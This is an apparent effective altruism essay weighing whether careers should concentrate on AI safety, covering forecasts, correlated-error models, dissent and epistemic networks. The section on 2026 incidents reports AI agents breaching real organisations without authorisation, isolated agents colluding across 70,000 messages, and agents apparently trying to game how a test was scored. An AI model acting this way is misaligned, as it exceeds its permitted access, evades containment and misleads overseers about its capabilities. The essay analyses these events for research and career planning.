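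Public attention matters for the same reason. In *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected*, a forum discussion, a commenter distinguished two meanings of "neglected". Under the first, a problem is neglected until society makes an effort comparable to the move away from fossil fuels. Under the second, it is neglected only if it gets so little attention that working on it is automatically the best choice, even for people with a big comparative advantage elsewhere. AI safety is still badly neglected by the first standard, since $1.85 billion a year is a tiny fraction of what the world spends on that move. By the second, it has clearly become less neglected, though not necessarily enough to change most people's choices.

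The commenter's test was whether media attention would lead to action, and some of it now has. Manifund records that the chipmaker NVIDIA has committed computing power it values at $250 million to British research on AI safety and security, and that two American government agencies are funding university research on controlling and understanding AI systems. Coefficient Giving is helping Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. These mathematicians may have had no contact with effective altruism, and the more of them there are, the less difference an effective altruist makes by taking a standard research job.

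### MacAskill's proposal for neighbouring fields

This is partly why MacAskill wants the movement to look beyond standard AI safety. In October 2025 he proposed that it work on neglected questions such as the welfare and character of AI systems, AI-driven persuasion, concentration of power and the governance of space. He thought people entering these areas would generally do more good than additional people in technical safety or safety-related governance.

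He argued that AI safety had fellowships that trained newcomers and, at some employers, starting pay on the order of $1 million a year including equity, while many of the other areas had almost no route in. He said the other areas also suited people who were willing to follow unusual arguments and change their minds quickly. He accepted that much of this would matter less if transformative AI arrived within about three years. But he pointed out that a 20-year-old student might need three years of preparation before contributing to AI safety, and so would be too late to help much in that case.

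MacAskill argues for a different kind of concentration, since most of the areas on his list concern AI. He wanted perhaps 15% of people in the movement to work mainly outside its established causes at first, rising to 30% or more, while work on global health, animal welfare, AI safety and biosecurity continued. Someone could accept the whole proposal and still think 80,000 Hours was right to focus on AI.

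Toby Ord, another philosopher in the movement, argued that expecting AI systems to take over is not enough reason to ignore the other areas until that danger has passed. Suppose there is a 90% chance of an AI takeover, and a 90% chance that humanity wastes most of the future's value even if it avoids one. The chance of a very good future is then 1%. Eliminating either danger raises it to 10%, but halving both raises it to about 30%. Halving both is also probably easier than eliminating one.

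MacAskill also considered a less symmetrical case, with a 90% risk of takeover and a 50% loss of value from other problems. The expected value of the future is then 5% of the best possible. Eliminating the risk of takeover would raise that to 50%, while halving both problems would raise it to 41%. He still thought the mixed strategy would be easier.

His second case is less favourable to a change of direction than he suggests, because one person's career can reduce either problem only slightly, not halve it. Cutting the takeover risk by one percentage point raises the expected value by 0.5 points, while cutting the other loss by one point raises it by only 0.1. To do more good, a person working on the other problems would therefore have to cut more than five times as many percentage points. The gap is wider for proportional cuts, since removing a tenth of the takeover risk raises the expected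 value by 4.5 points and removing a tenth of the other loss raises it by 0.5, a ninth as much. If the same proportional increase in effort removes the same share of either problem, and 1,100 people work in AI safety, a newcomer would do more good on the other problems only if fewer than about 120 people worked on them in total. If ten areas shared the loss equally, the limit would be about 12 people in each. An area with almost nobody in it could meet that condition, but would soon reach the limit.

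One reader rejected Ord's assumption that the two dangers are separate. The reader expected superintelligent AI to take control of the future from humans, for good or ill, after which most of the questions on MacAskill's list would hardly matter. On this view, nearly all the value depends on whether the AI is friendly, and work on persuasion or democracy is useful only if it helps make the AI friendly. The position is consistent, but it requires confidence about what happens after a successful transition as well as about the danger beforehand.

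Wei Dai, who favours pausing AI development, questioned whether people could solve the neglected problems in time. Working out whether AI systems are conscious, for example, might take decades of philosophy. Dai also worried that a new movement would become attached to its own solutions and make it harder to agree on a pause. MacAskill answered that a problem doesn't have to be fully solvable for work on it to have a high expected value. He thought the returns to a slowdown diminished at least as fast as a logarithm, so extending one from six months to a year would be worth at least as much as extending it from ten years to twenty.

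Dai replied with a formula in which the chance of handling one problem well is 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10), where x is the length of the pause. As x goes from 0 to 10 to 20, that chance rises from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, so the second step helps less than the first. But the chance that four such problems all go well rises from about 6% to 32% to 59%, so the second step helps slightly more than the first. If extra workers have the same effect as extra time, the rule that doubling a field halves the value of the next entrant does not hold when success depends on several problems at once. Someone who joins one of the four fields would add little until the other three also made progress.

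The rule also fails for very small fields. Taken literally, it assigns enormous value to the first few people in a new area, even though they may have no colleagues, mentors or clear question to work on. MacAskill suggests in his footnote that returns may increase at first and then level off. Another reader thought the neglected areas were about as important as AI safety but would not want typical newcomers to enter them, because feedback was scarce and people could easily have no effect or do harm. The reader thought the people who might do well there were unusually wise and thoughtful, and would also do very well in AI safety.

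Ana is also better than most people at both jobs, so which one she should choose depends on how much worse the next-best person would be in each. An experienced philosopher who is one of a handful of people able to work on AI welfare may have a strong case for doing so, even if she would also make a good safety researcher. A capable programmer with no taste for open-ended questions probably doesn't, even if few people work in the field.

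Counting the people who work on a question can also mislead, because the next entrant's value may depend on who the others are as well as on how many there are. One person who already worked on several of these questions would not have wanted to double the number of people working on them if all the newcomers leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. Such newcomers might draw attention away from problems that a different outlook would handle better.

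In practice, MacAskill differed little from the reader who doubted that newcomers should enter the new areas. MacAskill acknowledged that these areas could not yet absorb many people, and expected most of those interested to work on something else while a few built organisations and looked for promising projects. The reader was open to people entering them in three or four years if better openings appeared. Money may not be the main constraint, since a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wrote in the same discussion that the team was willing to fund more work on these topics than it received applications for.

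## Careers staked on forecasts of transformative AI: the risk of shared error

People can only estimate how much good they would do by working in AI, and many effective altruists base their estimates on the same few forecasts and arguments. If those are wrong, many people could make the same career mistake, which critics call correlated error.

The case for AI risk work could be wrong about timing, severity or whether the work helps. Transformative AI might come later than forecast, or so soon that people still in training can't help.

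These mistakes have different consequences. Someone whose forecast is ten years off may still have built skills and institutions that will matter later, whereas someone who overestimated the severity of the risk has worked on a problem that needed little help. A mistake about whether the work helps need not affect everyone, because research on the internal workings of AI models could fail while methods for monitoring them succeed.

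Errors of timing may matter less than the amount of discussion suggests. Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) that most useful actions are the same across any reasonable range of dates, since companies need better risk assessment and governments need competent staff either way. A safety researcher replied that dates did affect their plans. With five years left they would scale up the best existing methods, with ten they would look for new concepts, and with twenty they would do more mentoring. But all of these are AI risk work, so an error of a few years would more often lead someone to the wrong job within AI than to the wrong cause.

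### How far forecasters still differ

The most careful recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which collected answers in April and May. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

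The experts' date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive this century. Including it gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. The forecasts are also about what panelists will agree on, which is not quite the same as what will be true. According to an update posted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had earlier revised a report after a critic, titotal, found an error in how it had framed a similar question.

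The same experts sounded less cautious when the institute asked how much AI would matter by 2040. On average, they gave an 11% chance that its impact would be comparable to the rise of humans, 24% to agriculture, and 35% to electricity. Their chance of transformative AI by 2040 is therefore 35%, or 70% if an impact like electricity's counts as transformative. AI could change the world that much without outperforming professionals in every occupation.

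Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) uses a different test, in which a single system must pass four tasks, including assembling a model car. In August 2025, 1,741 forecasters gave a median date of July 2032, with the middle half of the distribution running from November 2027 to December 2041. The median was June 2033 by the end of October 2025 and October 2032 by July 2026. These changes are small for a question whose median went from 2032 to 2047 in little more than a year after it opened.

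The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, expects much faster progress. It predicts when an "automated coder" will exist, meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This would come before AGI on most definitions. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his prediction back to around 2030. A few months later, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, shortened its forecasts slightly again. Brendan, who co-wrote the update, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The August forecasts all assume that development goes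 as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

The group's simplest model shows how sensitive such dates are to the estimate of how much AI already speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain over unaided speed doubles every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up would mean an automated coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, giving a date of spring 2028. If AI makes programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

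Kokotajlo also tried methods based on company revenue and on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. They all gave him basically the same answer, which he took as some reason for more confidence. But he had guessed the inputs to each one, and AI Futures Project staff acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. Agreement between three methods that depend on one person's judgement is weaker evidence than agreement between three people who worked independently. A thousand career plans based on one forecast are likewise weaker evidence for it than a thousand independent judgements would be.

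Recent shared errors about the speed of AI have mostly been underestimates, the opposite of what critics worry about. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts from the past 18 months and concluded that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. He reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% in September.

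Todd was judging forecasts from his own side of the argument, mostly against benchmarks and revenue. He notes that large effects on employment and GDP have not appeared, as he and most forecasters expected. Still, his record shows that a shared mistake can leave a community with too few people in AI as easily as too many.

Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 exists because people are forecasting different things under different conditions. But the uncertainty is still large when the definition stays fixed. The median expert's middle range for AGI runs from 2039 to 2065, a span of more than half a working life.

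### What the 2026 incidents confirm

Evidence about severity is better now than when 80,000 Hours made its decision. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* of their behaviour. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed separate failures at the end of July. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the company had misconfigured those tests.

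These cases confirm that advanced agents sometimes attack real targets without authorisation, and that companies can fail to contain them. Anyone who dismissed this as science fiction should now take AI risk more seriously. But the cases don't confirm that AI systems seek lasting power over people. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, a much narrower aim. A catastrophe on the scale that 80,000 Hours fears would require systems that keep pursuing their aims beyond one task and can resist attempts to stop them.

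The incidents are also poor evidence about whether more AI risk work would help. METR's investigation gave outsiders an account of what had happened, which is one of the things AI risk work is supposed to produce. But the leading companies already employed safety researchers, and the agents got out anyway. This could mean that more researchers are needed or that companies don't act on what researchers tell them, and the best jobs to take would differ in each case.

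### A thousand careers

A simple model shows what shared error costs. Suppose 1,000 people can choose between AI risk work and other work. The premise behind AI risk work, that the danger is serious and the work reduces it, has a 60% chance of being right. If it is right, a people in AI produce 3√a units of good, and if it is wrong, they produce nothing. The other b people produce √b either way. The square roots mean that returns diminish, so four times as many people do only twice as much good. The expected value is

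0.6 × 3√a + √b, where a + b = 1,000

If everyone works in AI, this comes to 56.9. The best split, with about 764 people in AI and 236 elsewhere, gives 65.1. The table shows how the answer changes with the probability.

| Chance that the premise is right | Best number in AI | Value of the best split | Value if everyone is in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 900 | 100.0 | 94.9 |
| 80% | 852 | 82.2 | 75.9 |
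| 60% | 764 | 65.1 | 56.9 |
| 40% | 590 | 49.4 | 37.9 |
| 20% | 265 | 36.9 | 19.0 |

Even with no doubt, 100 people should work elsewhere, because the last people to enter AI add so little. Doubt of 40% raises that number to 236. A critic who wants a third of the movement outside AI must therefore assume either much more doubt or a lower value for AI work. Greater certainty alone would not justify a defender's view that everyone should work in AI.

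New evidence changes the split only modestly. Suppose that incidents like those of 2026 were twice as likely if the premise is right as if it is wrong. Seeing them would raise the premise's probability from 60% to 75%, and the best number of people to have working in AI from 764 to 835.

If returns are linear, however, everyone should choose AI. Suppose each person in AI produces three units if the premise is right, and each person elsewhere produces one. With a 60% chance that the premise is right, an AI career is worth 1.8 units in expectation, for a total of 1,800 across 1,000 people. There is still a 40% chance that all 1,000 careers achieve nothing, but spreading people out would lower the expected value.

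This is why correlation by itself is a weaker objection than it sounds. Under diminishing returns, if each AI career had an independent 60% chance of success, about 600 would succeed, and putting everyone in AI would give about 73.5, compared with 56.9 if they all succeeded or failed together. The expected number of successes is 600 in both cases, but the first 600 are worth much more than the last 400, and people whose careers succeed or fail together risk losing the first 600 for a chance at the last 400. With linear returns, every success is worth the same, so correlation makes no difference to expected value.

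The truth probably lies between the extremes, because people in AI can be wrong about different things. Suppose the 60% is the product of a 75% chance that the danger is serious, which is shared by everyone, and an 80% chance that a given person's approach works, which is independent for each person. Putting everyone in AI then gives about 63.6. A community concentrating on AI can therefore recover some of the loss by spreading people over different approaches, but this doesn't protect it against being wrong about the danger.

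The model's result depends most on the factor of three, a value that favors the critics. With a factor of ten, about 973 people should work in AI, and with a factor of 100, all of them should. 80,000 Hours' hundredfold figures apply only at the margin, so they can't go straight into this formula. But anyone who accepts that AI has a very large advantage at every scale has little reason to worry about the model's result, unless they are wrong about that advantage.

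### The optimiser's curse

Concentrating career advice on AI risk could easily be a mistake, because people chose AI after using noisy estimates to compare many causes. James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision theorists, described the problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose ten causes are each truly worth 10, and a researcher's estimate of each is equally likely to be 5 or 15. Every estimate is right on average. But the chance that at least one is 15 is over 99.9%, so the top-ranked cause will almost always look 50% better than it is.

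An error in the shared estimate is a separate problem from correlation, and in one respect a worse one. In the model above, correlation didn't reduce expected value when returns were linear. But if the true factor for AI work is 1.5 rather than 3, an AI career is worth 0.9 in expectation, and all 1,000 people should be doing something else. Adding people who use the same estimate doesn't make it more accurate, though it may well make everyone more confident.

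The standard remedy is to adjust each estimate towards the typical value, and to adjust noisier estimates more. That would reduce the advantage of AI risk over malaria prevention, where researchers have measured the effects directly. AI risk could still rank higher, because a hundredfold advantage can shrink a great deal without disappearing.

The curse inflates the estimates that led people to choose a cause, but not evidence that arrives afterwards. For example, the fast progress of the past two years had not happened when 80,000 Hours' staff first ranked AI top. Such evidence guards against the curse only to the extent that the community is also willing to notice unfavourable evidence, which is harder once dissenters have left.

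Spreading people out gives some protection if nobody knows how large the bias is. If the true factor is 1.5, the split of 764 and 236 still gives 40.2, close to the best possible value of 42.5. Putting everyone in AI would give only 28.5.

### Earning to give and FTX

Effective altruists have made concentrated bets before. In its early years 80,000 Hours became known for promoting earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. By 2015 MacAskill was writing on its behalf that only a small proportion of people should do this for the long term. The organisation later said on its mistakes page that it had let itself become too closely associated with the idea.

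The episode shows that an adviser can leave people with a stronger message than it intends, which is a reason to doubt that its disclaimer about AI will be enough. Good advice can also become outdated quickly, as it did here when wealthy donors arrived and money became less scarce relative to people who could use it well.

The comparison with earning to give fails because the losses differ. Someone who had spent three years in finance had savings, a marketable skill, and a record of donations that were still useful. A specialist in AI alignment may have less to show for the time if the premise about AI turns out to be wrong. Earning to give could also support any cause, so the people who did it did not all depend on one forecast about the world.

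The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX is a closer example of correlated failure. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken up earning to give, and his FTX Future Fund became a major source of grants for work on the long-term future in 2022. When the exchange collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and said it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Largely unrelated projects on AI, pandemics and movement building lost their funding in the same week.

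FTX's collapse was the failure of a funder, and Bankman-Fried had committed fraud, so it is no evidence about whether the projects were any good. The movement's realistic alternative to FTX was less money, not the same amount from safer donors. Its avoidable mistake was to plan as if the money were secure. Careers also differ from funding, because money can disappear in days, whereas a researcher whose field declines keeps general skills and can look for another job.

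AI safety work still depends on a few sources of money. By Manifund's totals, Coefficient Giving expects to provide over half of the main funders' spending on AI safety in 2026. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that the AI safety community's investments in leading AI companies would make it fairly rich if transformative AI came soon. If AI progress stalled, those investments would probably lose value just as the case for AI risk work weakened. This arrangement is sensible for AI risk work, since the money would be available when it is most needed, but it exposes animal welfare and global health groups that depend on the same donors to a risk of losing funding, with no such benefit.

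### The rest of the world's effort

The best reply to the worry about concentration is that 1,000 effective altruists are a tiny fraction of humanity. Kuhn (2019), in *Has your "EA worldview" changed over time?*, suggested that a large funder can hedge between worldviews while everyone else has to work out which is right. Gregory Lewis disagreed. He thought people should ask how many people worldwide ought to be working on a problem. If that number is far higher than the number who are, they have a reason to join, even if they never settle their doubts about the worldview behind it.

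On this view, nobody has to be confident that AI risk is the most important problem. Lewis described his own work on the long-term future as a tiny part of an already diverse human effort, and he hoped and somewhat expected that it would turn out to have had little value. He argued that individuals should specialise, because someone who gives 30% of their time to biosecurity, 10% to AI and 20% to global health will do none of them well. A large funder gains less from specialising and can more easily spread its money.

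The strength of this reply depends on how many people outside the movement already do the other work. In the model, the best overall ratio, counting outsiders, is still 3.24 people in AI for each person elsewhere, so all 1,000 effective altruists should go into AI once about 309 outsiders work elsewhere. If another 1,000 outsiders already work on AI, the number needed elsewhere rises to about 617. The reply easily succeeds for a field as large as global health, but it fails for causes that few people outside the movement support, such as wild animal suffering.

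The effective altruism movement is a small part of the world's effort but a much larger part of the effort against AI catastrophe, where its members fund many of the organisations, advise many of the applicants and train many of the researchers. If they share a mistaken view of which research will help, there may not be enough outsiders to correct it. Lewis himself acknowledged that a community might coordinate better than individuals who each act on their own best guess.

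### Whether short timelines offer more leverage

Some people who doubt that transformative AI will come soon still plan as if it will. They reason that an early arrival would be more dangerous and would leave fewer people time to prepare, so one person could make more difference. If that were right, a shared error about timing would be easier to excuse, because it would lead people to plan for the scenarios in which their work matters most.

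Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tests this argument for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. By leverage it means the expected impact of a strategy if a given date proves correct, leaving aside how likely the date is. The leverage of work against AI takeover is

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

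People who favour short timelines usually consider only the first factor. The second covers the danger Ord raised, of wasting the future without a takeover, for example through a dictatorship, a war or a hasty choice of values. The two authors each estimated the chances of avoiding such failures and multiplied them. One got 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and the other got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. The first author's inputs for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, but 2035 is still the highest. This is mainly because an early date makes extreme concentration of power more likely, while a late one gives authoritarian countries more influence.

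On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth about 30% to 50% more in 2035 than in 2027. Cutting the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well achieve the larger cut. Donors probably can't, because new projects need time before they can use large sums well. For people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, Forethought tentatively favours dates around 2045, when it thinks humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover.

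They call all this a rough note and say they could easily have reached a different order on a different day. The estimates differ by a factor of about four or five on the value of the future in 2027 and 2035, though they give the same year the higher value.

The case for focusing on a scenario depends on leverage multiplied by probability. Someone who thinks the 2035 scenario is four times as likely as the 2027 one would need to reduce risk about five to six times as much in 2027 to justify focusing on it. An official who already works on AI policy might manage that, but MacAskill's 20-year-old student would still be in training.

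The harm from a mistake about timing depends on its direction, though. Forethought notes that people who prepare for an early date also build a research community that can turn to other problems if the date is wrong. But some work for later dates, such as supporting junior politicians or developing AI safety in China, takes years to produce results, and people who put it off may not be able to make up the time. If everyone in a community planned for 2027 and transformative AI arrived in 2035, the community would therefore lose some of the benefit of this slower work, even though AI was still the right cause.

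## Loss of dissent: the move from comparing causes to AI work

A community can correct a shared mistake only if some of its members can notice it. Several critics inside effective altruism fear that such people are gradually leaving or no longer have a reason to speak up. Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, made this criticism at length in a 2025 essay.

### Reardon's charge and Koehler's reply

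Reardon had noticed that people who once called themselves effective altruists now said only that they worked on AI safety. They seemed to think they no longer needed the movement now that it had led them to the right problem. Reardon thought they were confusing a means with an end. They had taken up AI safety because it looked like the best way to do good, and if they stopped asking what does the most good, they might not notice when their work no longer served that purpose. He compared them to someone who decides that a house or job will bring happiness and, after years of pursuing it, forgets why they wanted it.

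Reardon illustrated the change with a retreat of about 25 people, run by a local group that had replaced its effective altruist name with a neutral one. Three or four were vegetarian or vegan, where he would once have expected about 70%. A short talk on earning to give prompted questions one would expect from people new to effective altruism, such as whether any charities actually work. He says he fictionalised the retreat, so it is not evidence for his worry.

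Reardon's other examples are stronger. BlueDot runs introductory courses on AI safety, and its most accessible reading on the risks covered discrimination, copyright and privacy before any catastrophe. Several times, he had met people who had finished the course and seemed unaware that anyone worried about human extinction. He could see why organisers leave out the philosophy. They want to attract talented people, and hope the recruits will pick it up at work. The organisations that hire these recruits take on modest, respectable questions to gain influence, which they plan to use against the largest risks later. A commenter described how this can go wrong. New colleagues with other priorities shift an organisation's culture slightly, the staff who cared most about the original aim leave, and after this happens a few times, nobody is left who could change the culture back.

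Reardon complains that the movement has stopped comparing AI with animal suffering and poverty and, separately, that people inside AI safety are drifting towards work that matters less. The second complaint is not a reason to leave AI, and it should most worry people who are certain that AI is the most important problem. Reardon himself saw no crisis yet and thought most of the compromises so far were reasonable.

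Koehler, who runs 80,000 Hours' website, shared several of his worries but rejected his reading of the 2025 decision as a sign that 80,000 Hours thought the analysis was finished. She said an organisation always needs a measurable proxy for doing good. 80,000 Hours used to count career changes in several causes, and now it tries to get people working on making AGI go well. Staff chose both proxies by asking what would do the most good. As evidence that they were still asking, she said the chief executive had recently spent several weeks comparing problems within AI, including coups, misaligned systems and the welfare of digital minds. Her team also wanted readers to learn to think about scale and marginal value, although this would complicate the website and put some of them off.

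This shows that 80,000 Hours still compares problems, but its examples are all within AI. Advising people in many causes also had an advantage that Koehler's reply doesn't mention. Staff would have learned through their ordinary work if campaigns for farmed animals had become ten times as effective. Now somebody has to go looking for that news. Reardon answered that what mattered was whether 80,000 Hours put the method or the conclusion first, and he asked who would be left to teach the method.

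In a memo for a 2025 meeting of the movement's leaders, Koehler gave her own reasons to keep teaching it. She argued that AI work needs people who can think for themselves, because nobody has a proven way to make AGI go well that could be scaled up with more staff and money. Concern about AI-enabled seizures of power, for example, had become prominent only recently. She also thought that advanced AI would raise moral questions that common sense cannot answer, such as what rights AI systems should have. Finally, she thought that a field with so much money and power needs a community that rewards people for doing the right thing.

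In response to the objection that research agendas were now taking shape, Koehler agreed that this was true in some areas, such as control of computer chips, but said that people were still mostly working without a clear direction. One reader of the memo doubted that teaching the ideas achieves much, since they appeal mainly to people who already think that way, and saw their value in bringing such people together. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought that effective altruists in AI safety were still more likely than others to start useful new lines of research. She funds both fields, so she is well placed to judge, but she is also likely to think well of the people she has funded.

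None of this requires anyone to work outside AI. Koehler notes that a community able to switch to a more pressing problem would also be valuable, but she leaves that case aside. She therefore answers Reardon's second complaint much better than his first.

### What has happened to the organisations

The clearest institutional change is at Forethought. A commenter on a later essay by Reardon described its history. It was previously the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which promoted academic work on how to use scarce resources to improve the world as much as possible. It funded a yearly fellowship for dozens of doctoral students from several disciplines and brought them to Oxford for a month to work on their projects together. Forethought now studies how to navigate the transition to superintelligent AI, and its research seems to come mainly from its own employees.

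A group that works on AI can still disagree with prevailing views about AI. Forethought published the note that questions whether short timelines deserve priority, and Reardon welcomed Forethought's interest in history and in helping society reflect on its values. But Forethought's staff are unlikely to discover that they should all work on something else, because they no longer compare causes. The old fellowship also reached students who had no job in AI to protect.

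Two Oxford research centres have also closed. The Future of Humanity Institute, known for early work on existential risk, shut in April 2024, but the Oxford faculty it belonged to had frozen its hiring in 2020, so the closure is weak evidence of a change in the movement's priorities. The Global Priorities Institute, whose philosophers and economists studied how to compare ways of doing good, closed in 2025. Whatever the cause, few other places employed academics to work on that question.

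Evidence from other organisations points the opposite way. Rethink Priorities planned a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026 and thought it could use at least $9.3 million, partly for comparisons across causes and partly for a new AI strategy team. In May 2026 it launched a fund that divides donations among several causes, according to the EA Forum Team's *EA Forum Podcast (Curated & popular)*. Li, McCurdy and colleagues also report in *CEA is growing again* that 25% more people engaged with the Centre for Effective Altruism's community-building programmes in 2025. That growth is hard to reconcile with a general collapse, although it doesn't show what those people discussed.

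Money is also still available outside AI, although the commenter on Forethought first claimed otherwise. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had added $175 million to the $100 million it already planned to give through GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in 2026. The commenter conceded the point about large organisations but said fellowships and small grants for individuals were much scarcer than five years before. The reader disputed that too, listing mentoring schemes and courses that were still open. Small grants matter more to the survival of dissent than the total does, because money given through GiveWell buys bed nets, while a fellowship can fund someone to spend a year questioning how the movement ranks its causes.

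### The 2026 dispute about a settled answer

In March 2026 Reardon announced a project to rebuild the movement's in-person communities. He argued that the movement's best people "believe in the tools more than the conclusions", and blamed two trends for hiding this. Organisations had become more professional, and a consensus had formed that AI mattered more than every other cause. The trends reinforced each other, since an accountant, for example, can work for an AI safety group without having read any moral philosophy. Reardon thought this shift was a worthwhile experiment until FTX collapsed. It then became a refuge for people who wanted some distance from effective altruism, and few stayed to maintain the underlying ideas.

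The commenter who had described Forethought's history doubted that Reardon's hopes were consistent. The commenter thought a stable movement could not consist of people who value the tools more than the conclusions and also treat AI safety as a settled conclusion. Effective altruism aims to do the most good, so once it has decided how, people who do something else have little reason to take part. For example, someone who works in global health and can attend two conferences a year may learn more from two global health conferences.

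This commenter agreed that the average student who encounters effective altruism today should work on something related to AI, and said that many people in other fields think AI is the most important issue of the time. But those people had degrees, jobs and colleagues elsewhere, often because they had followed the movement's advice ten years earlier. The movement can therefore lose its experts on other causes even if nobody changes their mind or loses an argument. A third participant disagreed about the students, saying that competition for AI safety jobs was already fierce and that other work does at least as much good if the danger is either very small or nearly impossible to avert. They argued that AI can be the top priority only between those extremes, and did not think the range was wide enough to justify abandoning everything else.

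Reardon conceded that the organisations that control most of the money for training people had largely lost interest in views that reject transformative AI, and that this put other causes at an unfair disadvantage. But he thought people could disagree and still cooperate. In his view, the movement helped people choose a field and then kept them informed about what the world needed, but had never offered specialists lifelong professional benefits.

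Reardon also proposed judging his events by whether attendees push back on his opinions in ways that impress him. Many community-building programmes instead count how many participants go on to jobs or training places at a short list of approved organisations. Reardon's test is subjective, but it addresses a real problem. An organiser who reports to a funder on the number of people placed in AI safety gains nothing from a student who makes a good case against working in it.

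A reader who had thought about running such programmes objected that about half the potential audience thinks AI is obviously the biggest thing happening and the other half thinks it is overhyped, so an event that suits one half bores the other. Reardon replied that people should come to these events to form their views, whatever those turn out to be. He added that AI safety researchers badly need to understand why most educated people reject the prospect of transformative AI.

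Some of this disagreement is about the word "settled". Surgeons can be confident enough in a diagnosis to operate and still send the tissue to a pathologist. Similarly, a movement could send most of its people into AI and keep a few working on whether that is right. The two are consistent, but someone has to pay those few and give them a reason to stay, and according to the commenter, the movement is doing less of both.

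### Why a group may want people on the less likely option

Philosophers of science have worked out when a group benefits from dissenters. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher argued that the best way for a group of scientists to divide its work may not match what each of them should rationally believe. Suppose ten researchers face two rival theories, only one of which can be right. If all ten pursue the more likely theory, they have a 60% chance of solving the problem. If eight pursue it, they have a 55% chance, and the two who pursue the rival have a 20% chance. Splitting up therefore raises the group's chance from 60% to 75%, even though all ten agree about which theory is more likely.

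Kitcher noticed that ambition could lead scientists to split up this way. If the credit goes to one successful researcher at random, each of the ten has a 6% chance of winning it when they all pursue the favoured theory, while two who switch to the rival each have a 10% chance. Effective altruism may lack this incentive, because its funders and training programmes mostly reward work on AI. But Kitcher's scientists can pursue the rival theory without believing in it, and global health workers who agree that AI matters most are in roughly the same position. They are useful to the group even though they don't dissent, so long as the group still hears what they learn.

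Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, studied how groups learn in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). A simplified version of his model runs as follows:

1. Everyone must choose between two treatments. The old one works half the time, as everybody knows. The new one works either 60% or 40% of the time, and nobody knows which.
2. Each person starts with some degree of confidence that the new treatment is better, and uses it if that confidence is above 50%.
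3. Those who use it see how often it works, and tell the people they are connected to.
4. Everyone updates on what they have heard, by Bayes' rule, and chooses again.

Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each failure divides them by 1.5. Suppose the new treatment is better but succeeds in only four of the group's first ten trials. The odds fall by a factor of 2.25, so anyone whose confidence was below 69% drops under 50% and goes back to the old treatment. If everybody hears all ten results and nobody began above 69%, the whole group switches at once. Nobody uses the new treatment again, so no further evidence can correct the mistake. Four or fewer successes in ten would happen about 17% of the time.

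If each person hears only from a few neighbours, some will miss the bad results and carry on, and their later successes can win the others back. In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected groups reached the right answer more often, but fully connected groups agreed sooner. His 2010 paper found that stubborn members can protect a well-connected group in the same way. However, a group that is both stubborn and sparsely connected takes too long to agree.

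He compared the model to the history of research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the physician E. D. Palmer examined biopsies from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Because this one result was so widely known, most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the simulations with other settings and found that sparsely connected groups do noticeably better only when the problem is hard to learn about, because there are few researchers, each gathers little data, and the two options are nearly equally good. With more people, more data or a bigger difference between the options, a fully connected group is about as reliable and much faster.

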